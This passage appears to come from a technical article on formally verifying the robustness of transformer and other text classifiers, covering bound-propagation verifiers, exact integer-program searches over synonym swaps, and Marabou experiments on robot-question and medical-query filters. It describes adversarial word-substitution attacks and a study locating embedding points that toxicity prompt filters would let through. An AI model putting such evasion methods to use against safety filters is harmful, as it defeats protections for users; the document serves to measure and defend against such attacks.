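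Using both planes together does not reduce the error at the centre, and neither would any other concave upper bound. The product is 1 at the corners (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so a concave upper bound must be at least 1 at both corners and therefore at least 1 at the centre, which is halfway between them.

A score in BERT-base sums 64 such products, so the error at the centre can reach 64, or 8 after the division by √64. A bound of 8 would be tight if all 128 coordinates could vary freely, because the score could then reach 8 somewhere in the region. But the network computes queries and keys from the same few word vectors, so they vary together. Suppose a single number t between −1 and 1 controls all of them: every query coordinate equals t, 32 of the key coordinates equal t, and the other 32 equal −t. The score is then (32t² − 32t²)/8 = 0 for every t, but the planes still allow any score from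 −8 to 8.

Softmax then exponentiates this error. In a two-word sentence where both words' scores have this form, both true scores are 0, so each word always gets a weight of one half. But the verifier's bounds only place each score between −8 and 8, so the difference between them may be as large as 16, and e^16 is about 8.9 million. These bounds allow the first word's weight to be anything from about one in nine million to almost 1, so the verifier can't rule out that the head ignores either word almost completely.

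The error is much smaller in a small region. At the centre, it equals half the width of q's range times half the width of k's. If q and k both lie within 0.1 of zero, the error is 0.01 per product and 0.08 for the scaled score, and the verifier can bound the weight between 0.46 and 0.54. Proofs about transformers are feasible when the ranges inside the network stay narrow.

### What depth does to the bounds

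The ranges soon widen because each layer adds its own errors and passes wider ranges to the next. Doubling the widths of both q and k quadruples the error in their product. Shi, Zhang and colleagues built the first verifier for transformers and measured this effect in *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020).

Their method extends the linear bounds that Marabou also uses by default, and substitutes them backwards until only the input vectors remain. It bounds each product in an attention head with one plane above and one below. It breaks softmax into exponentials, a sum, a reciprocal and another product, and bounds each separately.

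Pure backward substitution is slow because each position in an attention layer depends on every position in the previous layer, so the number of matrices grows with the square of the sentence's length. Shi and colleagues therefore work forwards through the attention layers and write the bounds as functions of the changed words only. On small Yelp models, the combined method took about 26 seconds, compared with 140 for the purely backward method, and certified practically the same distances. A purely forward method took 12 seconds but certified only about two thirds of the distance.

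The test models classified the sentiment of Yelp reviews and of film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST). Shi and colleagues let the vector of one word move in any direction and looked for the largest distance, or radius, within which they could prove that the label stays the same. They also tried replacing the word with every other word in the vocabulary to find the nearest one that changes the label. The table gives the average straight-line distances over ten sentences for each model.

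| Data | Layers | Radius certified with interval arithmetic | Radius certified with linear bounds | Distance to the nearest word that flips the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| Yelp | 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| Yelp | 3 | 0.00000000071 | 0.072 | 1.090 |
| SST | 1 | 0.00027 | 0.454 | 0.658 |
| SST | 2 | 0.00000038 | 0.315 | 0.628 |
| SST | 3 | 0.00000000067 | 0.173 | 0.590 |

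On Yelp, the certified radius fell to less than a sixth of its value as the network grew from one layer to three. Accuracy stayed at about 91.5%, and the nearest word that flips the label was no closer. Most of the decline therefore seems to come from the bounds rather than from more fragile networks. This isn't certain, because a vector that belongs to no word might flip the label at a shorter distance. The true radius lies between the last two columns.

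Interval arithmetic does far worse. Its certified radius shrinks by a factor of between 300 and 1,400 with each added layer. If this continued, the radius for a 12-layer network would be around 10^−34, far below the rounding error in the network's computations.

These results also depend on several simplifications. Shi and colleagues trained small models from scratch, used ReLU instead of GELU, and left the standard deviation out of layer normalisation, which tightened the bounds with little loss of accuracy. They did not try BERT, which they considered too hard to verify tightly with the methods of the time. Changing two words instead of one also shrank the radii. For the three-layer Yelp model, the average fell from 0.072 to 0.035, even though the two-word test used sentences of at most 16 words instead of 32.

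The loose bounds were still somewhat informative. In a one-layer model, the words with the smallest certified radius were mostly words like "terrible", "great" and "best", and those with the largest were mostly full stops and words like "the". The bounds identified unimportant words more reliably than the model's gradients did.

A single Lipschitz constant limits how much the output can change for a given change in the input, without the need to track ranges. However, this limit can become very loose in deep networks because constants multiply from layer to layer, so a factor of 3 per layer becomes 531,441 over 12 layers. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) argues that forcing a network to have a small constant during training prevents attention from concentrating sharply on a few words, which many tasks need, and that the resulting guarantees are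 too weak to justify the loss.

### Zonotopes and DeepT

The example with t shows that a verifier loses most when it forgets that two quantities depend on the same input. Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021), in *Fast and precise certification of transformers*, addressed this with a verifier called DeepT, which represents regions as zonotopes. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes a zonotope as the set of points one can reach from a centre c by moving along each of several directions by any amount between −1 and 1:

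x = c + e_1·g_1 + … + e_m·g_m,  with every e_i between −1 and 1

The directions g_i are called generators. Different neurons can share the same e_i, so the representation records how their values vary together. In the example, t would be one such shared variable. A verifier could multiply out the score and collect the terms in t², which cancel to give the correct answer of 0.

Most products leave quadratic terms that do not cancel. These terms need bounds, and each bound usually adds a new generator. A deep transformer would soon have too many generators, so DeepT regularly merges some of them and loses a little precision. It also requires the softmax weights to add up to 1, which excludes many combinations that separate bounds would allow. Ordinary zonotopes suit cubes and boxes, and Bonaert and colleagues extended them to regions defined by straight-line distance or by the sum of the changes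 in all coordinates.

Bonaert and colleagues report certified radii that are, on average, 28 times as large as those of the best earlier method. They also gave the first certificates for transformers on long texts in which every word may be replaced by any of its synonyms. Checking all these combinations one at a time would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long. The synonym result is more useful for text than a larger radius around one word, because attackers substitute real words.

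The factor of 28 should be treated with some caution, because Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) write in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* that DeepT is much more efficient than the backward method of Shi and colleagues but does not verify more. The disagreement may come from the choice of baseline. The documentation of *DeepT* lists the combined forward and backward version among its comparisons, whereas Huang and colleagues refer to backward propagation. The combined version matched the purely backward one on small models, but it may lose more precision on deeper ones.

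### Tilting the planes

Later researchers returned to linear bounds and tried to tighten them. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* improved the bounds for softmax, and two papers from 2026 improved those for the product.

*Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) reports clearly higher precision on image classifiers with attention layers and repeats the test on a transformer for SST. Because the products in the attention layers are hard to express as a convex problem, it uses existing methods for them.

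Huang and colleagues, who include several developers of Marabou, start from the question of where a bound needs to be tight. Shi and colleagues chose planes with the smallest average error over the whole range of q and k. But a proof succeeds or fails at the input where the margin is lowest, and a plane with a good average may be poor at that point. The verifier doesn't know this input in advance, so Huang and colleagues let it adjust the planes during the proof. In the example, a mixture of the two upper planes with proportions 1 − α and α is

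1 + (1 − 2α)(q − k),  with α between 0 and 1

Every such mixture is a valid upper bound with the same average error. Changing α tilts the plane, making it tighter in one corner and looser in the opposite one. The verifier computes how the final margin depends on all the α values and improves them by gradient descent. At the centre, where q = k = 0, the bound is 1 for every α, so tilting the plane cannot reduce the error there.

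This may explain why the average gains were modest. On three-layer models, the mixtures increased the average certified radius by about 9% on Yelp and 3% on SST. They gave the largest radius in 58 of 60 Yelp cases, but the fixed planes sometimes did better on one-layer SST models. A proof at a given radius took up to 100 seconds with the mixtures and up to 21 seconds with the fixed planes.

Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, reach the same family of planes by another route in their tool BuFFeT. They write the lower of the two upper planes, U₁ = q − k + 1 and U₂ = k − q + 1, with the help of a ReLU:

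min(U₁, U₂) = U₁ − ReLU(U₁ − U₂)

If U₁ is smaller, the ReLU is zero and U₁ remains. Otherwise the ReLU equals the difference, and subtracting it leaves U₂. This formula is exact but not linear, so BuFFeT replaces ReLU(x) with the lower bound αx, where α lies between 0 and 1. Setting α = 0 gives the plane of Shi and colleagues, α = 1 gives the other plane, and values in between give mixtures of the two. This form is useful because methods for choosing α already exist from work on ordinary ReLU networks.

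BuFFeT has two versions. The rule-based one, r-BuFFeT, sets α to 0 if the negative part of the ReLU's input range is longer than the positive part, and to 1 if it is shorter. Taken literally, the printed formulas always give a tie, because both parts have a length equal to the width of q's range times the width of k's. But r-BuFFeT's results differ from the baseline's, so the program presumably calculates the range differently, perhaps by accounting for the input that q and k share. The optimising version, o-BuFFeT, searches for good values of α step by step.

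Liu and colleagues tested ten models on 140 tasks each. For both Yelp and SST, they used transformers with one, two, three and six layers, and TinyBERT, a compressed version of BERT with four layers. They compared r-BuFFeT and o-BuFFeT with a baseline, the combined method of Shi and colleagues. With one layer, the methods performed about equally. With six layers, r-BuFFeT certified radii up to 1.8 times as large as the baseline's, and o-BuFFeT up to 3.6 times. On TinyBERT, the largest gain was about 2.7 times.

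These are the best cases, and typical gains were smaller. In a separate test on the three-layer SST model, Liu and colleagues fixed the radius and compared the lower bounds on the margin. On average, BuFFeT improved the bound by 0.46%, the newer softmax bounds by 1.18%, and the two together by 1.61%. Even a small improvement can decide a borderline case. In one Yelp example, o-BuFFeT raised the baseline's negative lower bound above zero after about 800 steps, which completed the proof.

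The search takes much longer than the baseline. Finding the largest certifiable radius for the six-layer SST model took an average of 11 seconds with the baseline, 13 with r-BuFFeT and 974 with o-BuFFeT. For TinyBERT on the same data, the times were 4, 5 and 281 seconds. The ratio between o-BuFFeT and the baseline did not grow with depth, which suggests that o-BuFFeT could handle somewhat larger models.

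All 1,400 tasks allowed only one word to change. Huang and colleagues tested up to two and explain that when more than three words change, the certified radius becomes too small for a useful comparison. The models are also far smaller than BERT-base. The six-layer networks have 3,072 feed-forward units per token position in total, as many as BERT-base has in a single layer, and TinyBERT has 4,800. Liu and colleagues used ReLU throughout and left the variance out of layer normalisation in their standard models. They acknowledge the embedding gap and suggest using BuFFeT on boxes like those of Casadio and colleagues.

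### Exact encodings of simplified attention

DeepT, BuFFeT and the other transformer verifiers above are all incomplete. In *Are Transformers More Robust?*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022) aimed for exact answers by replacing the network's softmax with sparsemax, which also turns scores into weights that add up to 1 but consists of linear pieces. For two words with scores of 0.5 and 0, softmax gives weights of about 0.62 and 0.38, and sparsemax gives 0.75 and 0.25. For scores of 2 and 0, softmax gives about 0.88 and 0.12, while sparsemax gives exactly 1 and 0.

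Sparsemax sorts the scores, determines how many of them get a positive weight, subtracts a common threshold and replaces negative results with zero. Liao and colleagues encode the sorting and the choice of positive weights with binary variables, as in the mixed-integer encoding of a ReLU. They also use a linear form of layer normalisation, but the products of queries and keys are still quadratic, so the result is a mixed-integer program with quadratic constraints. The optimiser Gurobi can solve it exactly, but much more slowly than a linear one.

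Their network had one layer, two attention heads with four coordinates each, and about 1,600 neurons. It used ten time steps of 14 measurements to predict whether a car was about to leave its lane, not to classify text, and only the last time step could vary. Even so, the program had about 2,500 binary variables and 700 quadratic constraints. Without special techniques, five test questions averaged 39 minutes each, and some reached the one-hour limit.

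Two techniques reduced the average time to under four minutes. One computes tighter ranges for the sparsemax weights before the search begins. The other searches outwards from the original input in thin shells, because counterexamples often lie close to it and the ranges within a small shell are narrow. If time runs out, the verifier has still proved robustness for the shells it has finished. In a larger comparison on 60 inputs, some questions still took more than an hour.

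The exact answers allowed a fair comparison between the transformer and an ordinary ReLU network of similar size. The transformer was slightly more accurate, at 98.3% against 97.5%, but less robust on 32 of the 60 inputs and more robust on 26. In a second test with five networks of each type and a smaller region, the ReLU networks were robust on all 100 inputs and the transformers on 69. An incomplete verifier would have given weaker evidence that the transformers were less robust, because its bounds might have been looser for them.

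Sparsemax did not reduce accuracy on this task, so a designer could choose it for a new classifier. But replacing softmax in an existing language model would change its outputs, so a proof about the changed network would not apply to the original. In 2026, Huang and colleagues still judged that exact SMT and mixed-integer methods could not handle transformers the size of BERT.

### Limits that no algorithm can remove

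Verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) shows that the corresponding problem is harder for transformer encoders, the type of transformer that text classifiers use. The problem is to decide whether a given encoder produces a specified output on at least one input. For the idealised encoders common in theoretical work, this is undecidable, so no program can answer it correctly in every case, however long it runs.

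The problem becomes decidable when numbers have a fixed number of digits, as they do on real computers. In some settings, however, it is NEXPTIME-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions can be checked in exponential time. Researchers have proven that no algorithm can solve such a problem in polynomial time, whereas the same claim about NP-complete problems is believed but unproven.

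These theorems rule out a practical exact verifier that works for every encoder and every property. They do not rule out a proof of robustness for a particular sentence, because the general problem covers inputs of any length, whereas a region around one sentence fixes the number of tokens and limits how far each may change.

Another way to get exact answers is to treat the network as a black box and run it on every sentence in a finite region. Softmax, GELU and depth then cause no difficulty, because the program only needs the network's outputs. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) applies this approach to models as large as Llama, Gemma and Mistral, though to answer a different question. Its tool starts from one prompt, follows only the most likely next tokens at each step, and calculates the exact probability that the text within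 these limits has some property, such as a gender bias. The result holds only for that prompt. Replacing words in the prompt with synonyms sometimes changed the results considerably.

For robustness, the main obstacle is the number of possible sentences. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 tokens, so there are roughly 10^90 sequences of 20 tokens. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a sound verifier with access only to the network's outputs must, in the worst case, test every input in the set being verified, because any input it skips might be a counterexample. This is practical only for small sets. For larger ones, the verifier needs to use some structure in the set to rule out many sentences at once.

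## Exact search over word substitutions

One way to define the region is to list the permitted substitutes for each word, which makes it a finite set of sentences. If the classifier looks up each word in a fixed table and passes the vectors to a ReLU network, a solver can search the whole set without running the network on every sentence. Any counterexample it finds is a text that a user could type.

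### Choosing words with an integer program

Tomonari, Nishino and Yamamoto (2022), in *Robustness Evaluation of Text Classification Models Using Mathematical Optimization*, express this search as an integer program. Their example is the sentence "this movie is good", in which "film" may replace "movie", and "nice" or "great" may replace "good". This gives 2 × 3 = 6 sentences. Each candidate word has a variable b, which is 1 if the sentence uses that word and 0 otherwise. Two equations make the solver choose exactly one word per position:

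b_movie + b_film = 1

b_good + b_nice + b_great = 1

The vector at the second position is then

v_2 = b_movie·v_movie + b_film·v_film

which is simply the vector of the chosen word. "This" and "is" have no substitutes, so their vectors are fixed. The program encodes the network's ReLUs with further binary variables, as mixed-integer verifiers do, and a last constraint requires the "negative" score to exceed the "positive" one. Among all solutions, the solver looks for one that minimises the number of swapped words:

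b_film + b_nice + b_great

If the program has no solution, the network is robust on all six sentences. Otherwise the solver returns a sentence that flips the label with the fewest swaps.

During the search, the solver temporarily allows fractional values of b. With b_good = b_great = 0.5, the fourth position holds a vector halfway between "good" and "great", which doesn't correspond to any word. Such vectors loosen the bounds and slow the search, but they can't appear in the final answer, where every b is 0 or 1. Excluding them is an advantage over a proof about a region of vectors. As Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, a network can fail somewhere in the continuous region and still be robust on all the real words in it.

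Tomonari and colleagues tested very small networks. Each takes 200 word positions as input and represents each of 20,000 words as a vector with two coordinates. The resulting 400 numbers go through one hidden layer of 64 ReLUs to two output scores. They tested the networks on 500 sentences from SST2, a two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, and 1,000 film reviews from IMDb. SST2 texts average nine words and IMDb reviews 159. Gurobi took at most a few seconds per text, although a review with 80 replaceable words and one substitute for each has about 10^24 versions.

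### Fewest swaps and accuracy under attack

For each dataset, Tomonari and colleagues compared three networks. One had standard training, and the other two had adversarial training, one on attacks found by TextFooler and the other on attacks found by the solver. TextFooler greedily replaces words with synonyms but doesn't guarantee the fewest swaps. Both attack methods used the same synonym lists.

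Accuracy under attack is the share of texts that the network labels correctly under every permitted combination of word swaps. The other measure is the minimum number of swaps needed to flip a text's label, averaged across texts.

| Data | Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Mean fewest swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | standard | 0.838 | 0.280 | 1.99 |
| SST2 | adversarial, TextFooler | 0.820 | 0.478 | 2.31 |
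| SST2 | adversarial, solver | 0.820 | 0.516 | 2.49 |
| IMDb | standard | 0.819 | 0 | 4.81 |
| IMDb | adversarial, TextFooler | 0.815 | 0 | 5.86 |
| IMDb | adversarial, solver | 0.807 | 0 | 7.28 |

TextFooler and the solver gave the same accuracy under attack for all six networks, so the exact search affected only the number of swaps needed to flip a text's classification. For "an occasionally funny but overall limp fish-out-of-water story", the solver needed one swap, from "funny" to "hilarious", while TextFooler made three.

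This agreement may not hold when the attacker has a limited number of swaps, because an attack that wastes swaps can run out of them and make a vulnerable text look robust. Yang and colleagues allowed attacks to change fewer than a quarter of the words and gave each attack the same substitutes. Against BERT on IMDb, TextFooler flipped the prediction for 71.4% of the texts, while their own search, which tries to use few swaps, flipped 89.9%. On MR, a set of shorter film reviews, the figures were 33.8% and 65.0%.

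The IMDb results also show that accuracy under attack can fail to reflect the benefit of adversarial training. Long reviews allow so many combinations of word swaps that every review has at least one that flips the prediction, so all three networks score zero. Yet flipping a prediction takes about 50% more swaps for the network trained on the solver's attacks than for the one with standard training.

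On SST2, adversarial training clearly increases the number of texts that no combination of substitutions can flip, from 140 of 500 to 239 with TextFooler's attacks and 258 with the solver's. The difference of 19 texts could be chance, especially since there was only one network of each kind. The average for the fewest swaps needed to flip a text is harder to interpret on SST2, because it presumably leaves out the texts that can't be flipped, and the three networks' averages would then cover different texts. IMDb has no such texts, so its averages are easier to compare.

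### What the synonym lists let through

A counterexample made of real words may still be a bad sentence. Tomonari and colleagues asked nine native speakers to rate the IMDb attacks from 1 to 4, with three ratings per text. On the network with standard training, the solver's texts averaged 2.51 for grammar and 2.37 for similarity of meaning, compared with 2.18 and 2.16 for TextFooler's. The solver's texts also scored higher on the other two networks, and texts with fewer swaps generally got better ratings.

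These scores are still low. A 2 for grammar means one or two clear errors. A 2 for similarity means that the meaning changed considerably but the label probably didn't, and a 1 means that the label may have changed too. With averages around 2.4, some texts probably received a 1, and for those the network's new answer may be correct. Accuracy under attack would then count some reasonable decisions as failures.

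The program can produce sentences that make little sense, partly because it checks each word swap only by itself. A substitute must be the same part of speech as the original word and have a similar vector in GloVe, a standard table of word vectors. A sentence encoder must also rate the sentence with that one swap as similar to the original. The program runs these checks to build its lists of substitutes before the search starts, so they don't cover combinations of swaps. In one SST2 attack, "a charming and often affecting journey" became "a ravishing and normally influenced journey", although each swap had passed the checks.

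GloVe is also an unreliable guide to synonyms because it places words that occur in similar contexts close together. In *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*, La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020) note that these words can be opposites, such as "good" and "bad".

### Trying every sentence up to a few swaps

The integer program requires a piecewise-linear network. Yang and colleagues avoid this restriction by setting a maximum number of swaps, r, and running the classifier on every version of the text that r or fewer swaps can produce. For a fixed r, the number of versions grows only polynomially with the length of the text, whereas finding the fewest swaps that flip a label is NP-hard in general. The number of versions still grows quickly with r. A text with 100 replaceable words and five substitutes for each has about 20 million versions with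 exactly three swaps and 2.5 billion with four.

The method treats the network as a black box, so it also works for BERT-base. The table shows the share of 200 sampled texts per dataset for which no combination of up to r swaps produced a wrong label. The BiLSTM is an older and much smaller recurrent network.

| Data | Network | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 3 | r = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | BiLSTM | 64.0% | 42.0% | 28.0% | 22.0% |
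| MR | BERT | 80.0% | 60.0% | 43.5% | 32.5% |
| IMDb | BiLSTM | 84.4% | 68.0% | 54.5% | – |
| IMDb | BERT | 87.3% | 74.1% | 61.5% | – |

On both datasets, BERT was more robust than the BiLSTM. For IMDb at r = 3, a proof for BERT took an average of 6,448 seconds, almost two hours, while a counterexample took eight seconds. Yang and colleagues give no IMDb results for four swaps because the proofs would have taken too long.

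They also estimated how common the harmful combinations are by sampling 5,000 random variants of each text, with up to a quarter of the words changed. For 90.7% of the IMDb texts, BERT classified more than 90% of the variants correctly, even though their attack had succeeded on 89.9% of texts. A classifier can therefore have near-zero accuracy under attack and still handle nearly all random substitutions correctly. Accuracy under attack matters most when someone is deliberately trying to fool the system.

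### The maximal safe radius

La Malfa and colleagues measure distance between word vectors rather than counting swaps, which treats a close synonym and a distant one alike. The maximal safe radius of a text is the distance from its embedding to the nearest point where the network's classification changes when only selected words can vary. They compute lower and upper bounds on this radius, as Shi and colleagues do for transformers.

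The lower bound comes from two incomplete verifiers, CNN-Cert for convolutional networks and POPQORN for recurrent ones. The upper bound comes from a tree search for real substitutions that flip the label. Each level of the tree changes one more word, and the search favours branches where the network's confidence has fallen most. The distance to any text whose label flips is an upper bound on the radius.

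The lower and upper bounds are far apart, averaging 0.007 and 0.646 of the embedding space's diameter for single-word changes on SST with 50-dimensional GloVe vectors. The upper figure is partly an artefact of using the whole diameter for any word where the search finds no substitution that changes the predicted class. The rest of the gap may come from loose lower bounds or from vectors that don't correspond to any word.

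The lower bound depends strongly on the number of coordinates per word. On SST, with embeddings trained for the task, it fell from 0.278 with five coordinates to 0.002 with 100. Exact studies have a similar reason to use tiny embeddings, but these can limit accuracy. Tomonari and colleagues' networks with two coordinates per word reached about 82% on IMDb, while Yang and colleagues' BiLSTM and BERT models exceeded 91%.

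With small embeddings, La Malfa and colleagues proved that some IMDb reviews keep their label when any single word changes to any other word in the vocabulary. For each word, the lower bound on the safe distance was larger than the diameter of the embedding space, so it covered every replacement. This guarantee needs no synonym list. It makes sense for a long review, where no single word should decide the sentiment, but it would be a defect for "this movie is good", because replacing "good" with "bad" should change the label.

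The substitutions behind the upper bound also need careful interpretation, because the search checks parts of speech but not meaning. In one review, replacing "art" with "graffiti" in "this is art paying homage to art" turned a positive prediction negative. In another, the search replaced "many" with "worst", which may make a negative prediction reasonable. La Malfa and colleagues acknowledge that judging similarity of meaning would require considering context.

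### Words that guarantee a prediction

In *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021) use verifiers to find the smallest set of words that, if left unchanged, guarantees the same prediction however the other words vary within their regions. Each region is usually a box around the vectors of the k nearest words, not a finite set of words.

One of their algorithms learns from counterexamples. Suppose it is explaining why a network calls "this movie is good" positive.

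1. It starts by fixing no words. The verifier finds a counterexample in which "movie" and "good" have changed, so any valid explanation must contain at least one of them.
2. It tries fixing "movie". The verifier finds a counterexample that changes only "good", so any valid explanation must contain "good".
3. It tries fixing "good". The verifier proves that the prediction can no longer change, so "good" is the explanation.

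At each step, the algorithm proposes the smallest set of words that includes at least one from every counterexample so far. Any valid explanation must also include a word from each counterexample, so the first set that the verifier proves valid is the smallest possible explanation. The method can also give words different weights and look for the valid set with the lowest total weight.

The networks had up to six layers and 20,000 parameters and represented each word with five coordinates. The tests used 40 texts from each of SST, Twitter and IMDb. One explanation can take many verification queries, so hard cases were slow. Adding a quick search for counterexamples that change few words reduced the time in one case from 115 seconds to 10, and in several others it produced an answer where the basic version had reached the two-hour limit. Regions also had to stay small for the explanations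 to be informative. For one SST review, the smallest explanation was already the whole review at an epsilon of 0.1.

The results exposed a weakness in Anchors, a popular tool that uses sampling to find words that nearly always preserve a prediction. On SST, its explanations for fully connected networks preserved the prediction in 99.6% of sampled variations on average, but only 12.5% of them passed formal verification, and none passed for convolutional networks. Some of these failures may involve only vectors that match no word, so they do not show that real substitutions would break the explanations. La Malfa and colleagues point out that Anchors was never meant to give such guarantees, and they show how to add the fewest words that make an explanation robust.

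The same method can detect certain biases. A researcher can forbid the algorithm from including, for example, the names of actors and directors in an explanation. If no valid explanation remains, changing the names alone, within their regions, can change the decision. La Malfa and colleagues found this in some film reviews.

La Malfa and colleagues used the SMT-based verifier Marabou on sentiment classifiers in 2021, before Casadio and colleagues described their 2024 paper as the first to use a complete verifier of this kind for natural language. La Malfa and colleagues also tested another verifier, Neurify. They found Marabou fast on fully connected ReLU networks and Neurify more efficient on convolutional ones. The literature tables in the 2024 paper leave out both this study and that of Tomonari and colleagues. In 2023, Casadio and colleagues made a narrower claim, that they knew of no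 earlier work on geometric or semantic regions of sentence embeddings. The 2021 study does not contradict that claim because it used word vectors.

Tomonari and colleagues used an integer-programming solver instead of an SMT solver. They also began in 2021, with *Verification of text classification model using mathematical optimization solver*, which they presented at a Japanese conference.

### Word and character edits since 2025

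Exact search over word substitutions seems to have had no direct successor since 2025. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) and the 2026 work of Bouri and colleagues define the same kind of finite set, but both certify robustness over it with bounds instead of an exact search.

*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) bounds the effect of character edits, including insertions and deletions, which synonym lists can't express. For convolutional classifiers, the method computes a Lipschitz constant G, the most that one edit can change the margin. For example, if the margin is 2.5 and G = 1, two edits cannot change the answer. The check takes a single run of the network, whereas one earlier method could need tens of thousands. On AG-News, a set of news articles, the method verified 38.8%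 of texts against any single edit and 13.9% against any two.

In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) applied exact checks to regions of vectors. They tested three classifiers that screen prompts for toxic content, built on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. They verified only the last step, which turns a weighted sum of a vector's coordinates into a score between 0 and 1. They drew boxes around the vectors of known toxic prompts and looked for the lowest score in each box. This is easy to calculate exactly, because each coordinate takes whichever of its two limits lowers the sum. For all three classifiers, they found points inside the boxes that the classifier would let through. They could not turn these points back into text, so the results do not show whether any user could write a prompt that reaches them.

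## Standard and adversarially trained classifiers compared with an SMT verifier

Lists of substitute words miss most of the ways people rephrase a question. In a 2025 journal paper, Casadio and colleagues instead drew boxes around sentence embeddings and used the SMT-based verifier Marabou to compare training methods. On boxes built from word-level changes to questions like "Are you a robot?", the verified rate was 11.69% after standard training and 45.12% after adversarial training. The paper's tables support this main result well, but they give much weaker support to its explanation of the result and to its claim that data augmentation lowers verified rates.

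### The datasets and their rewordings

Besides the robot questions, the experiment uses 2,917 queries, 1,417 medical and 1,500 non-medical, collected from Reddit forums such as r/AskDocs. A filter trained on them could stop a chatbot from giving medical advice. Most of the robot questions are rewordings of the same question, while the medical queries cover many unrelated complaints.

ANTONIO, the team's software library, alters each positive sentence at up to three levels. At the character level, it makes five variants by inserting, deleting or repeating a letter, swapping two letters, or replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard, as in "Are you a ronot?". At the word level, it makes six variants by deleting a word, repeating a word, changing the word order, changing a verb's tense, changing a verb's number, or adding a negation. At the sentence level, it uses Polyjuice, a version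 of GPT-2 trained to rewrite text, to make five variants.

The team did not build word-level boxes for the medical data because some word-level changes alter what a patient is asking. "Can u tell me if you are not a chatbot?" is still a question about identity, but "no pain when straightening knee" reports something different from "pain when straightening knee". The team used Polyjuice only on the medical data. The two main comparisons therefore differ in both their data and their kind of rewording, and either could explain a difference in their results.

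The encoder, Sentence-BERT, stays fixed throughout. ANTONIO uses principal component analysis to reduce the embeddings from 384 dimensions to 30, keeping the directions in which the data vary most. Having fewer input dimensions makes training and verification faster.

### Fitting the boxes

An axis-aligned box fits badly when the embeddings inside it lie along a diagonal. For example, the box around the points (1, 1), (−1, −1), (0.1, −0.1) and (−0.1, 0.1) runs from −1 to 1 in both directions and has an area of 4, most of it empty. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives a box about 2.83 long and 0.28 wide, with an area of 0.8.

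ANTONIO finds such a rotation with a singular value decomposition. If each row of the matrix X is an embedding, the decomposition is

X = U Σ Vᵀ

where the columns of V are the directions of greatest spread. Multiplying X by V makes these directions the new axes. Casadio and colleagues rotate the dataset before they draw the boxes, so a single sentence's variants may still lie at an angle to the axes. In their 2026 work on toxicity filters, Kezins and colleagues compute a separate rotation for each cluster of prompts and apply it to the classifier's weights as well, which leaves every score unchanged.

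The experiment also includes epsilon-cubes as a control. With epsilon at 0.05, each side is 0.1 long and the volume in 30 dimensions is 10^−30. The word-level boxes have a similar average volume, 1.28 × 10^−30, although a few large boxes can dominate such an average. For the robot classifier with standard training, Marabou verified 1.79% of the cubes and 11.69% of the word-level boxes, so the shape of a region matters as well as its volume.

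ANTONIO can also build much larger regions. It can draw a single box around all positive sentences, then shrink it to exclude negative ones. For each negative sentence inside, it moves one side of the box just past that sentence, choosing the side that excludes the fewest positive ones. It can also sort the positive sentences into 50 to 250 clusters and draw a box around each cluster. These regions were too large. ERAN, an incomplete verifier that encloses each layer's outputs between linear bounds, verified at most 6% of them, even for networks trained on them.

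With epsilon at 0.005, by contrast, ERAN verified 88.67% of the robot cubes for the classifier with standard training and 98.22% for the one trained adversarially on the same cubes. Cubes this small contain hardly any unseen rewordings. The training method makes a large difference only for regions between these extremes.

### Searching a box for its worst point

Adversarial training needs a quick way to find a point in the region where the network does badly. Casadio and colleagues use projected gradient descent. It starts from the original embedding x̂ and repeats one update:

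x(0) = x̂

x(t+1) = clip_S [ x(t) + γ · sign(∇ₓL(x(t), y)) ]

L is the loss, which is high when the network gives the right class y a low score relative to the other class. The sign of its gradient shows whether increasing each coordinate would raise or lower the loss, without the size of the effect. The search then moves by the step size γ, and clipping returns any coordinate outside the region S to the nearest limit.

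In the usual version, γ is a single number, which suits a cube. A box has sides of different lengths, so Casadio and colleagues give each coordinate its own step. Suppose a box runs from 0.2 to 0.4 in the first coordinate and from −1 to 1 in the second, and each step is a quarter of the side. If the loss rises with the first coordinate and falls with the second, the search moves from the centre (0.3, 0) to (0.35, −0.5) and then to (0.4, −1). Another step would lead to (0.45, −1.5), and clipping would bring it back to (0.4, −1). With steps of 0.05 in both coordinates, the search would need 20 steps to reach −1 in the second coordinate.

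Training then adds the loss at the point the search found to the loss at the original sentence. The search runs again in every pass through the data because the worst point moves as the weights change.

Data augmentation doesn't train on most of the box. Suppose two variants have embeddings (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the network's margin for the right class is 1.5 − x − y. The margin is 0.5 at both variants, so augmentation finds no error to correct. But the box also contains the corner (1, 1), where the margin is −0.5. Gradient search would move directly to that corner. A box in 30 dimensions has about a billion corners, and augmentation with word-level changes trains on seven points.

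### What Marabou proved

All the classifiers have the same architecture, with 30 inputs, 128 ReLUs and two output scores. The table gives their accuracy on test sentences, averaged over five training runs, and Marabou's verified rates.

| Data and boxes | Training | Test accuracy | Verified rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, word-level | standard | 93.57% | 11.69% |
| Robot, word-level | word-level augmentation | 94.59% | 11.30% |
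| Robot, word-level | adversarial, on epsilon-cubes | 92.24% | 41.93% |
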